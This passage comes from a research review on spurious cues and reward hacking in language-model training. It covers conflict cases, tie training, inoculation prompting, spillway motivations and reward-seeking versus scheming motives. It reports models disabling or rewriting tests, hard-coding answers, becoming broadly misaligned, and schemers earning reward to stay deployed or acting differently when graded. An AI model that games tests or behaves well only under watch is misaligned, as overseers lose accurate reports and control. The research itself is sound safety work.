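The 2 percent in CoinRun is both a share and a number of levels. When the size of the training set is fixed, the share and the number rise together, so an experiment can't separate their effects. This was the case in the GPT-2 experiments that varied the share of prompts with only the shortcut. The distinction matters to developers with a very large data set, because a thousand conflict cases would be a tiny share of it.

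The feature-strength study tested this by adding counterexamples labelled according to the weaker feature. For example, when the original classes were Spanish code and English prose, the counterexamples were Spanish prose and English code. The number of counterexamples affected which feature the fine-tuned models and probes learned, but their fraction of the training data did not.

A simple model suggests why. Suppose a linear classifier can use length, with a signal of size 1, and correctness, with a signal of size 0.1. Every answer also has some unique detail of size 1, which the classifier can use to memorise that answer. After long training with the logistic loss, such a classifier approaches the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that get every training example right with a margin of at least 1. It can then rely on length and memorise the n conflict cases, or put a large weight on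 correctness. Memorising costs extra weight for every conflict case, while the cost of using correctness is the same however many there are. The best compromise gets this share of its margin on ordinary answers from length:

100 / (101 + 4n)

| Conflict cases in training | Share of the margin from length | Cue followed in new conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Length |
| 10 | 71% | Length |
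| 25 | Just under 50% | Correctness, barely |
| 100 | 20% | Correctness |

The formula doesn't include the number of ordinary answers, which hardly matters once there are thousands of them because memorising so many would be too hard. The classifier needs more conflict cases when the intended feature is weaker.

The share of conflict cases matters more when training stops early or a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Margins then stay small, so each ordinary example continues to affect training updates almost as much as each conflict case, and ordinary examples can outnumber conflict cases. If the number of training steps is fixed, adding ordinary examples also makes the model see each conflict case less often.

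In the comparison of post-training methods that used spurious correlations of 10 and 90 percent, language models often, but not always, did worse at 90 percent. Preference-based methods such as DPO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context.

### Two kinds of conflict case

As in the GPT-2 experiments, one kind of conflict case may not be enough. Long wrong answers that the overseer rejects show that length isn't sufficient for approval, but short correct answers that the overseer approves are needed to show that length isn't necessary.

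The feature-strength study measured how often one kind of example that separates the two cues is enough. For each pair of features, the researchers trained on three of the four combinations and tested on the fourth. In the language example, the model was trained on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, labeled by whether the passage was code, and then tested on English code.

Adding the third combination to the training data moved nearly every result across 663 pairs towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 in log-odds. The model handled the fourth combination, which was still missing from training, correctly in 69 percent of cases. The method failed systematically when the stronger feature had previously led by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, or roughly 330,000 to 1.

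These failures were largely confined to safety-relevant behaviours such as lying. The competing feature also mattered. When it was leetspeak, which changes the spelling of the entire text, the third combination had almost no effect. So if a developer wants a classifier to detect lies, and all their examples of lies share a strong stylistic feature, they probably need examples of all four combinations.

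### Training on equally good answers

Developers need to know the artifact to write conflict cases. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes *tie training*, a method that can work without this knowledge. A "tie" is a pair of equally good answers to the same prompt. Developers add ties to the ordinary preference data and choose at random which answer to label as better. The loss function stays the same.

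Suppose the two answers are equally correct but differ in length, and the model scores the longer one m points higher. If the random label favours the longer answer, it pushes the weight on length up with strength 1 / (1 + e^m). If it favours the shorter one, it pushes the weight down with strength 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The second push is stronger whenever m is positive, and the difference is

tanh(m/2)

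which is 0.96 at a margin of 4, 0.20 at a margin of 0.4, and zero when the model is indifferent to length. The weight on correctness doesn't change, because the answers don't differ in correctness.

Training on ties therefore stops by itself when the artifact no longer affects the score. Training on conflict cases can continue past that point, until the model penalizes the artifact. That may be why the correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* went too far for lists and flattery.

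Moya and colleagues analysed DPO for a simple kind of policy whose margins stay small. They proved that such a policy will generally put some weight on a spurious feature if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with features that do matter. This happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. In their experiments with a small neural network, accuracy on a test with reversed correlations stayed at about 25 percent as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training data were ties, accuracy reached about 70 percent with enough data.

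They also calculated how much ties reduce the weight on spurious features. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in training, and let k be how much the spurious features vary within ties compared with ordinary pairs (measured by variance). If all the spurious features vary equally, the remaining weight is at most

α / (α + (1 − α)k)

of what it was without ties.

| Share of ties | Weight left if k = 1 | Weight left if k = 5 |
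|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

Experiments with linear models matched the formula at k = 5. The researchers saw substantial reductions with just 10 percent ties. The formula assumes small margins, which means the ordinary pairs keep influencing what the model learns, so the result depends on the share of ties rather than their number.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to recommend one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Other details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table shows accuracy when the test kept, removed or reversed this correlation. Ties made up 30 percent of the data in the last two rows.

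| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differed little in spurious details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differed a lot | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties saw more data in total, but this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because equal amounts of the two kinds of tie had different effects. Oddly, the model in the last row did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. The ties may have pushed some weights slightly below zero, which the theory doesn't predict, or the test sets may have differed in difficulty.

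A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two answers equally, so developers can save effort by choosing ties that it scores unequally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then picked the ties with the largest difference between the model's two scores. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is that difference, so a tie with a difference of 4 has about 31 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.5.

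On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. Even 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. In a second task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers. The safer answer usually contained more of a particular emoji than the other answer in training, but less of it in the test. Selection raised accuracy only from 59.3 to 68.4 percent on this task.

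The experiments in both papers used a language model with only a billion parameters and artifacts that the researchers planted. Ties are harder to identify in ordinary preference data. Developers could let annotators mark two answers as equally good, or ask a model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality and then check the result. Training on these ties should reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs between the tied answers, even one that nobody has thought of. This would be an advantage over corrections that need a formula for each artifact, but it has not been tested on natural data.

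### Mixing in good examples from elsewhere

Developers could also leave a flawed set of tasks unchanged and add separate training in good behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to follow a short constitution whose rules included "Never Game an Evaluation", then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that the model could hack. They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating or by making a special case of the test.

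In models not trained on the constitution, this training raised the hacking rate on one half of ImpossibleBench from 3 to 38 percent. The models trained on the constitution also learned to hack. In further runs, the researchers filled about a quarter of each training step with questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and a language model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. This did not reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench.

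These questions were not conflict cases for the coding tasks. A model could follow the constitution in conversation and hack the tests in coding environments, and this earned more reward than being honest in both. The constitution training still had some effect on tasks unlike the coding environments. After the same reinforcement learning, the models trained on the constitution cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks with a stated, exploitable grading rule.

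A second experiment in the study shows that a model can learn to answer harmful requests in one form without becoming much more likely to answer them in another. The researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 percent of new rewritten requests before this training and 82 percent after 60 steps, but its answers to plain requests barely changed. Models trained on the constitution took longer but reached about the same rate after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed this further, and they reached 65 percent after 120 steps.

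Coding environments that can't be hacked would be closer to true conflict cases. Suppose a share h of the environments accept an exploit and the model can't tell which ones. An exploit then succeeds with probability h, so exploiting earns more reward on average whenever h is larger than the success rate of honest attempts. If the model solves a task 20 percent of the time, exploiting earns more even when three quarters of the environments can't be hacked, but if it solves the task 90 percent of the time, more than 90 percent of them must be hackable.

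If the model *can* recognise the hackable environments, the sound ones provide no protection, because it can hack only where hacking works and do honest work elsewhere. Sound environments therefore need to look like the flawed ones. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test this, since all their coding environments were hackable. They suggest that constitution training might work better in larger amounts or in tasks with several steps, like the coding tasks.

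### Who labels the conflict cases

To add a conflict case, developers must decide which answer is right. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the developers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training data was consistent with either goal. In other cases the developers know what they want, but the grader can't recognise it.

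In *Countdown-Code*, a weak check labelled the conflict cases wrongly. The task is a number puzzle in which the model combines several numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and the test is in another, but it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. To get fine-tuning data, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were cheats. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and because the researchers kept everything that passed, the cheats went into the data as examples of good work.

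Only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning, but several others did after it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from near zero to above 96 percent. Some models were much less affected, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without hacking.

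This fits the earlier calculation of how rare behaviours grow. Fine-tuning on the cheats probably made them just common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce. Fine-tuning also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to hack without fine-tuning changed the target number.

The researchers then made fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. More cheats generally led to earlier hacking, and two of the three models also ended up hacking less when trained on the 5 percent set. The researchers attribute this to the share of cheats, but the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 400. A comparison with the main experiment suggests that the share does matter. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time after seeing about 190 cheats among 15,599 solutions,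 but about 80 percent of the time after training on a set with just 100 cheats among 2,000. However, the larger set also contained more honest solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

The share of cheats may matter in *Countdown-Code*, and the number of counterexamples in the feature-strength study, because only the cheats compete with the other training examples. Honest solutions and cheats are alternative answers to the same kind of puzzle, so their proportions affect how often the model will try each. A single rule can explain both counterexamples and ordinary examples, so they don't compete in this way. *Countdown-Code* contrasts its result with earlier work on data poisoning, in which a nearly constant number of malicious examples was enough whatever the size of the data set.

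Correcting the labels during reinforcement learning also helped. Every cheat in this environment involves a forbidden file edit, so a simple comparison of the files can detect it. The researchers reduced the reward for detected cheats from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and in each case the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20 percent. Larger penalties worked better. Even with the smallest penalty, an honest solution earned more reward than a cheat, although a cheat still earned more than a failure.

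A human overseer's mistakes are rarely so easy to detect. The overseer in the earlier example decided 70 of 100 conflict cases by length and 30 by correctness, which gave length a lead of 40 verdicts. Suppose the developers add 400 more conflict cases and the overseer judges them in the same way. Length now matches 350 of the 500 verdicts and correctness matches 150, a lead of 200. The extra cases make both cues less reliable predictors of the reward, but they weaken correctness more than length. Adding conflict cases shifts the balance towards correctness only if the overseer judges more than half of them correctly.

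Ties depend on the overseer in the same way. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post about the method, a reader describes developers who can observe only whether an answer looks good after a careful check, not whether it is good. Ties chosen by careful checking would still reduce the weight the model gives to looking good at a glance, but the reply agrees that they can't improve the model beyond what the check can assess. If even a careful overseer rates a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one as equally good, training on the pair pushes the model to score them equally. A model that had given more weight to correctness than to polish would then learn to give correctness less weight.

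## Naming one of the cues in the training prompt

Developers can also change the training prompt while keeping the same examples and rewards, and this can change which cue the model learns. Researchers have used such prompts in two opposite ways. *Explicit prompting* names the intended feature, with a sentence such as "judge only whether the answer is correct". *Inoculation prompting* asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and developers drop the request when they use the model.

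### Naming the intended feature

The feature-strength study tested the effect of naming one feature in the training prompt, using its pairs of competing features. For example, to teach Qwen3-1.7B to sort passages by how many figures they contained, the researchers used a prompt that described that feature and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. The passages and labels stayed the same, so the competing feature still predicted every label. The researchers compared the result with training on a neutral prompt of the same form.

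Naming a feature made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more in the large majority of 1,326 tests. Naming also usually helped when the classifier had favored the other feature, which is the case developers care about. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming worked well even for lying, which ranks near the bottom of the features.

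One likely reason is that a model that can follow the instruction can use the named cue to get some training examples right from the start. Those examples then do less to teach it any other cue, just as early reliance on length weakens the training signal for correctness. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which would explain the 27B result, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

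The instruction hardly affected the probes' choices. It came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model processed every word, but the activations for the passage barely changed, and a probe that averages them made nearly the same choice as before. The instruction seems to affect how the model uses what it has detected rather than what it detects.

To use explicit prompting, developers only have to describe the feature they want. They don't need to know which artifact competes with it.

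### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025, both with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in the same way. Next, the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation, in every training example. When they tested the resulting model without that sentence, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When the sentence added in training was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

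The method therefore suppresses whichever habit the prompt names. If developers named the intended feature in training and then removed the prompt, they might weaken the feature they wanted. Explicit prompts should probably stay in place after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of its topics, which made the correlation easy to find. The test data reversed the correlation.

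Ambiance was the less informative cue because it only narrowed the score to two or three values, but ordinary training still taught the model to rely on it. The researchers tried six inoculation prompts, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", and averaged the results over at least 10 training runs. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than training normally and adding a warning at test time.

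Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing. The method also worked when food was the artifact and the reviews had no topic lists.

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2 7B only on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. Presumably it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these programs without learning to cheat.

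### Why a request can weaken learning

Both groups give roughly the same explanation. A model learns little from a training example if the prompt already makes it behave as the example does. In supervised training, the push towards Spanish is 1 minus the probability of a Spanish answer. If a request for Spanish raises that probability from 1 to 95 percent, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose training brings a behaviour to a level T* under the training prompt, and a share k of the change carries over to ordinary prompts. The change under ordinary prompts is then

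k × (T* − level the training prompt elicits before training)

The table applies this to an invented model that starts at 10 out of 100 for both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. The training examples show both at 90, and none of the prompts elicits any more of the wanted behaviour.

| Training prompt | Unwanted behaviour it elicits at first | k | Unwanted behaviour after training | Wanted behaviour after training |
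|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Weak request | 50 | 1 | 50 | 90 |
| Strong request | 90 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

The formula predicts that a prompt protects better against an unwanted behaviour if it elicits more of that behaviour before training. In the ambiance experiment, the correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90. It was lower in the other settings, at 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy and 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit.

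The formula also predicts that asking for one trait can keep a model from learning another, if answers with the first trait tend to have the second. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on brief, playful answers and asked for brevity, the model learned almost only playfulness. But when they trained it on playful, empathetic answers and asked for playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Asking for long answers could similarly keep an assistant from learning correctness, if the starting model is more accurate when it writes more.

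Tan and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on what the model associates with the prompt. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in Spanish as "Bob" and in capitals as "Alice". When they then trained it on capitalised Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

Some results don't fit the theory. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 base model cheat, yet some inoculated it. The model may have learned the link between the request and cheating early in training. Small changes in wording also mattered more than the theory suggests. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

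### When the prompt becomes a trigger

If every training prompt contains the request, the data fit at least three rules: always behave this way, behave this way when asked, or behave this way whenever this particular sentence is present. Developers want the model to learn the second rule, but by adding the request they have also created the third, which is a new shortcut.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* looked for this shortcut in seven versions of the two groups' experiments. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, often suppressed what the model had learned, occasionally as much as a real inoculation prompt did. Such a sentence lowers k in the formula and also weakens the wanted behaviour, as in the last row of the table. A fixed inoculation prompt weakened the wanted behaviour too in several of the experiments.

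The researchers then replaced the fixed prompt with up to several thousand rephrasings, so that no single sentence could act as a trigger. This usually restored the wanted behaviour, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. The evidence is uneven, with one run per condition and relatively weak models. In the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts even made the habits carry over better to new questions. The post concludes that inoculation is a real effect but that earlier results partly reflect the change of prompt. The ambiance result is less open to this objection because Wichers and colleagues had tested prompts about the wrong topic.

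Triggers can also hide bad behaviour. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often become hostile or deceptive when answering unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The models still wrote insecure code, so the sentence only protected against the broad trait it named.

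*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this training with GPT-4.1, then tested the model with different system prompts. Misaligned answers returned under several of them, including harmless ones. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training prompts and found that the word mattered more than its meaning in the sentence. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned answers, though the rate varied widely between runs. These results suggest that the models had learned to give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the request, a rule broader than "when this sentence is present" but not the same as "when asked".

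One remedy is to add examples that separate the rules. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) puts the request only on examples of the unwanted behaviour and gives clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts. This teaches the model what to do when nobody asks for the behaviour. It reduced leakage of the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted one. Showing the clean examples more often helped further. But developers have to sort the examples first, and mistaking bad examples for clean ones substantially increased leakage. The opposite mistake did little harm.

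### Prompts that change what the policy tries

In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which answers the policy samples, so asking for a behaviour may help the policy discover it. If a weak request raises the share of answers that use a hack from 1 to 10 percent, training pushes the policy towards the hack about nine times as strongly, but a request that makes nearly every answer a hack leaves almost nothing to reinforce.

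Prime Intellect varied the prompt in its planted-keyword experiments, where the hidden keyword was "silver". One system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Another allowed it to "optimize for any scoring patterns". The table shows when the keyword took over, meaning that at least half the answers contained it from then on.

| System prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
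|---|---|---|
| None | Step 64 | Step 66 |
| Restriction | Step 41 | Step 53 |
| Permission | Step 51 | Not within 100 steps |

The restriction sped up hacking in both models, although it never mentioned silver. Prime Intellect suggests that the mention of metals made related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. This would fit the evidence that more common behaviours grow faster. However, the post gives one figure per condition and doesn't report how often each prompt produced "silver" before training. The permission prompt also had opposite effects in the two models. The runs measured hacking with the prompts in place, so they don't test whether permission would have reduced hacking once the prompt was removed.

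*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties and filters for detected hacks, using Qwen3-4B. In its coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. It did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of answers at first, but after 200 steps of ordinary training it hacked in about 79 percent. Inoculation was unreliable. In some runs the model hacked little when tested, while in others it learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt both described the loophole and asked the model to pass the tests, but it also harmed coding performance the most.

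Telling a model that hacking is acceptable may change what it learns from hacking, even when it still hacks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a model in real production environments, where it learned to hack and became seriously misaligned in other ways. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the wider misalignment disappeared, although the model could still learn to hack. This fits Tan and colleagues' account, in which the prompt provides an explanation for the examples other than bad intent.

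### A separate outlet for reward

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* goes further by teaching the model a motive that the prompt can switch off. A *spillway motivation* is a mild desire for a high score that developers can easily satisfy. During reinforcement learning, developers tell the model in the prompt that this desire is unsatisfied. After training, they use the prompt to satisfy it by telling the model that its score will be 1 whatever it does. They hope that only the model's intended motives will then affect its behaviour.

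The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could not earn the reward but one with hard-coded answers could. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the spillway model on documents about a fictional AI with this motivation, then on a "warm-start" of 200 worked examples in which the assistant was unsatisfied and chose to hack.

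| Method | Hacking in the test |
|---|---|
| Inoculation with the best general request | About 50% |
| Inoculation that named the hack | About 0% |
| Spillway with warm-start | About 10% |
| Spillway without warm-start | About 100% |

The comparison favours the spillway method, because the inoculated models had no preparatory training. The benefit may also have little to do with the new motive. After the warm-start, the model already hacked about 40 percent of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied, so it had less hacking left to learn during reinforcement learning. This would also explain why the prompt that named the hack worked. But the researchers found that in several of 95 runs, the amount of hacking learned in training didn't match the amount in the test.

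The model hadn't fully learned the intended motive either. When unsatisfied, it hacked even on simple tasks where an honest program would have earned full reward. The warm-start had included no examples of an unsatisfied assistant working honestly.

### How much developers must know about the artifact

Inoculation requires developers to predict the unwanted behaviour and sometimes to describe it quite exactly. Tan and colleagues' sentence about an evil assistant worked on three data sets, including one with only unusual tastes in art, music and literature. But *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that simple prompts failed against misalignment from more realistic reward hacking. The only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the training data. Such a prompt may work by leaving the model nothing to learn from the data, useful or not.

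Choosing among prompts by how strongly they elicit a behaviour also requires a way to measure that behaviour. The spillway method is meant to need less advance knowledge, since a desire for score could motivate any hack. But so far its warm-start has used the same hack that reinforcement learning later rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works against an unforeseen hack.

Developers who can describe a hack precisely can often detect it too, and could then simply penalise it. In the Qwen3-4B coding environment, a penalty based on a perfect detector kept hacking at about 0 percent. With a detector that was right 90 percent of the time, hacking averaged 15 percent, because one run learned to hack anyway. Inoculation may still be useful when a policy could learn to evade the detector, or when answers that contain a hack also contain work worth learning from.

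## When the artifact is the grader's own judgment

Penalties, conflict cases and inoculation prompts all require developers to separate the artifact from the reward, which they can't do when the artifact is the grader's verdict, because the verdict is the reward. For the overseer who was sometimes misled by length, the cue "what this overseer will approve" matches all 1,000 verdicts, while length matches 970. The approval cue would still match every verdict if the overseer made many more mistakes.

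A model has to predict the verdict and can get it wrong. If it predicted this overseer correctly only 95 percent of the time, length would be the more reliable cue. But these errors come from what the model doesn't yet know about the grader, and further training usually reduces them.

### Why conflict cases don't help

The table shows what three rules earn when the assistant chooses between two answers.

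| Choice in training | Follow correctness | Follow length | Follow predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct or short wrong | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Short correct or long wrong, judged by correctness | Reward | No reward | Reward |
| Short correct or long wrong, judged by length | No reward | Reward | Reward |

When length and correctness conflict and the overseer judges correctly, a model that follows the length rule is penalised, but a model that predicts the overseer's verdict also gives the short correct answer. Only the cases that the overseer misjudges distinguish a model that aims for correctness from one that aims for approval, and in those cases the model that aims for approval earns more reward. If developers find some of these cases and correct the verdicts, the model can update its prediction, since reward now depends on the corrected verdicts. Højmark and colleagues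 conclude that training cannot penalise a reward-seeking model that anticipates its grader correctly.

This matters mostly outside training. If no grader is present, or the grader can't check the work, nothing keeps a reward-seeking model doing what its developers want. It may also score well on safety tests because it recognises what they reward. Training it to behave better may only teach it which situations have strict graders. A previous study by several of the same researchers offers some early evidence for this last concern, since safety training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

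Reward-seeking is a matter of degree and can depend on context. A model may think about graders in programming tasks, where tests are visible, but not in ordinary chat. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is reward hacking, but it may have no beliefs about the grader.

### Why reward need not become a target

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model trained on reward need not come to want reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and reach for it. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the robot had such a thought and acted on it. Otherwise, Turner's account gives no more reason to expect the robot to value reward than to value the colour of the room.

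One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour models that aim at reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as clean floors. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but animals mostly pursue food, sex and safety.

The argument is weaker for language models, which were trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. Turner has since accepted that reinforcement learning can therefore find and strengthen thoughts about reward. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce the kind of model the argument was originally about, one that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In Turner's view, most reward hacking so far consists of unintended solutions, such as hard-coded test answers,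 and doesn't show that models value reward itself. A reader of Turner's follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, doubted that this distinction is natural.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly. They count a model as reward-seeking if it writes double quotes because it expects the grader to prefer them, even if it would never give up the task for the reward. Evidence of reward-seeking in this sense therefore doesn't refute Turner's prediction.

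### Several motives that fit the reward equally well

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris also start from selection, but they conclude that selection doesn't determine the motive. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. A reward-seeker would aim at this reward directly. A *schemer* would have some other long-term goal and earn high reward to stay in use. A *kludge* would combine narrower motives, such as passing tests, scoring well with the reward model and exploiting faulty tests. All three could earn the maximum reward. An agent that only tried to do what its developers intended would earn less wherever the reward is flawed.

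The reward doesn't determine which of the three motives a model learns, so other influences must, which Mallen and Shlegeris call *implicit priors*. A preference for simplicity would favour a single motive that works everywhere, while a preference for speed would favour narrow habits that need little reasoning. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers. Pretraining may favour the intended motive if the developers have described it clearly. Training also rarely optimises a model completely, so a motive that earns slightly less than the maximum reward can survive.

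Reinforcement learning in varied environments should also strengthen the more general motive of seeking reward. In an unfamiliar environment, a kludge may have no suitable habit, while a reward-seeker only has to work out what earns reward. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough. The order of events could also matter more than this model allows, because an agent that loses reward for an obvious hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

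Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motives with the same advantages. Others include being deployed and getting the highest return on each separate action. Developers might expose a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, a credible offer of high reward for bad behaviour. A reward-seeker should take the offer, but a model motivated to stay deployed should refuse it. If developers keep removing models that fail such tests, they may end up with one whose motives are harder to detect.

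A small difference at the start of training could determine which of several equally rewarded motives a model learns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026), from the research group Geodesic, analyses this for a policy that chooses between several patterns of reasoning. As with other equally rewarded behaviours, the more common pattern increases its lead as long as the policy still sometimes fails.

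Suppose a policy at first fails in 90 percent of attempts, succeeds through the intended reasoning in 6 percent, and succeeds through reward-seeking in 4 percent. By the time it fails in only 1 percent, the intended reasoning accounts for about 91 percent of attempts and reward-seeking for about 8 percent. If the starting figures for the two patterns are swapped, reward-seeking ends at about 91 percent. The reward rises identically in both cases, so developers couldn't tell them apart from the reward alone.

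This calculation uses exact gradients. With a limited number of sampled answers, chance in the first few steps can also decide the result, especially if the two patterns start out equally common. The Geodesic post offers the model as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about real language models.

### How variety in training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (March 2026) asks when reward-seeking would win if it starts out rare but has an advantage. Its toy model divides a policy's answers in each training environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward is

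p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the chance of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward with it (the reward-seeking skill) and l is the average reward without it (the *local skill*). Local skill consists of habits that work in one environment, such as a standard way to fix a certain kind of bug. Reward-seeking grows while the *skill gap*, s − l, is positive, and it grows slowly while p is small.

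Both skills improve with practice, at a rate that depends on how often the policy uses each skill and on the skill's *learnability*, meaning how quickly practice raises its reward. Within a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher skill and spreading before local skill catches up, or by starting level and improving much faster. If local skill catches up early, reward-seeking stays rare.

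Training on many environments changes this race if learning carries over between them. Suppose the skill gap in one environment shrinks steadily from 0.5 to zero over 100 steps. Reward-seeking that starts at 1 percent then ends at only 1.3 percent, as in the earlier calculation for an artifact with a shrinking reward gap. Now suppose the policy trains on N such environments at once, and each environment's push towards reward-seeking carries over to the others at half strength, while local skill doesn't carry over. The push is then 1 + 0.5(N − 1) times as strong, but the gap still takes 100 steps to close.

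| Reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed for it to reach half of all answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 8 |
| 0.1% | About 80 |
| 0.01% | About 800 |

*Physics of RL* calls this number the *critical diversity*. In its calculations, a rarer starting behaviour also needs more environments, and the relationship is nearly linear on logarithmic scales. The result depends on what carries over between environments. If local skill also carried over at half strength in the example, the gap would close faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference.

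The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills, learnabilities and similarity to each other. More variety again favoured reward-seeking, as long as it helped on average and carried over at least as well as local skill. The simulations rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable, so we can infer little from them about how many environments a real training run would need.

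The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Every answer either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, and one number per environment describes how likely it is.
- Both approaches can eventually earn full reward.
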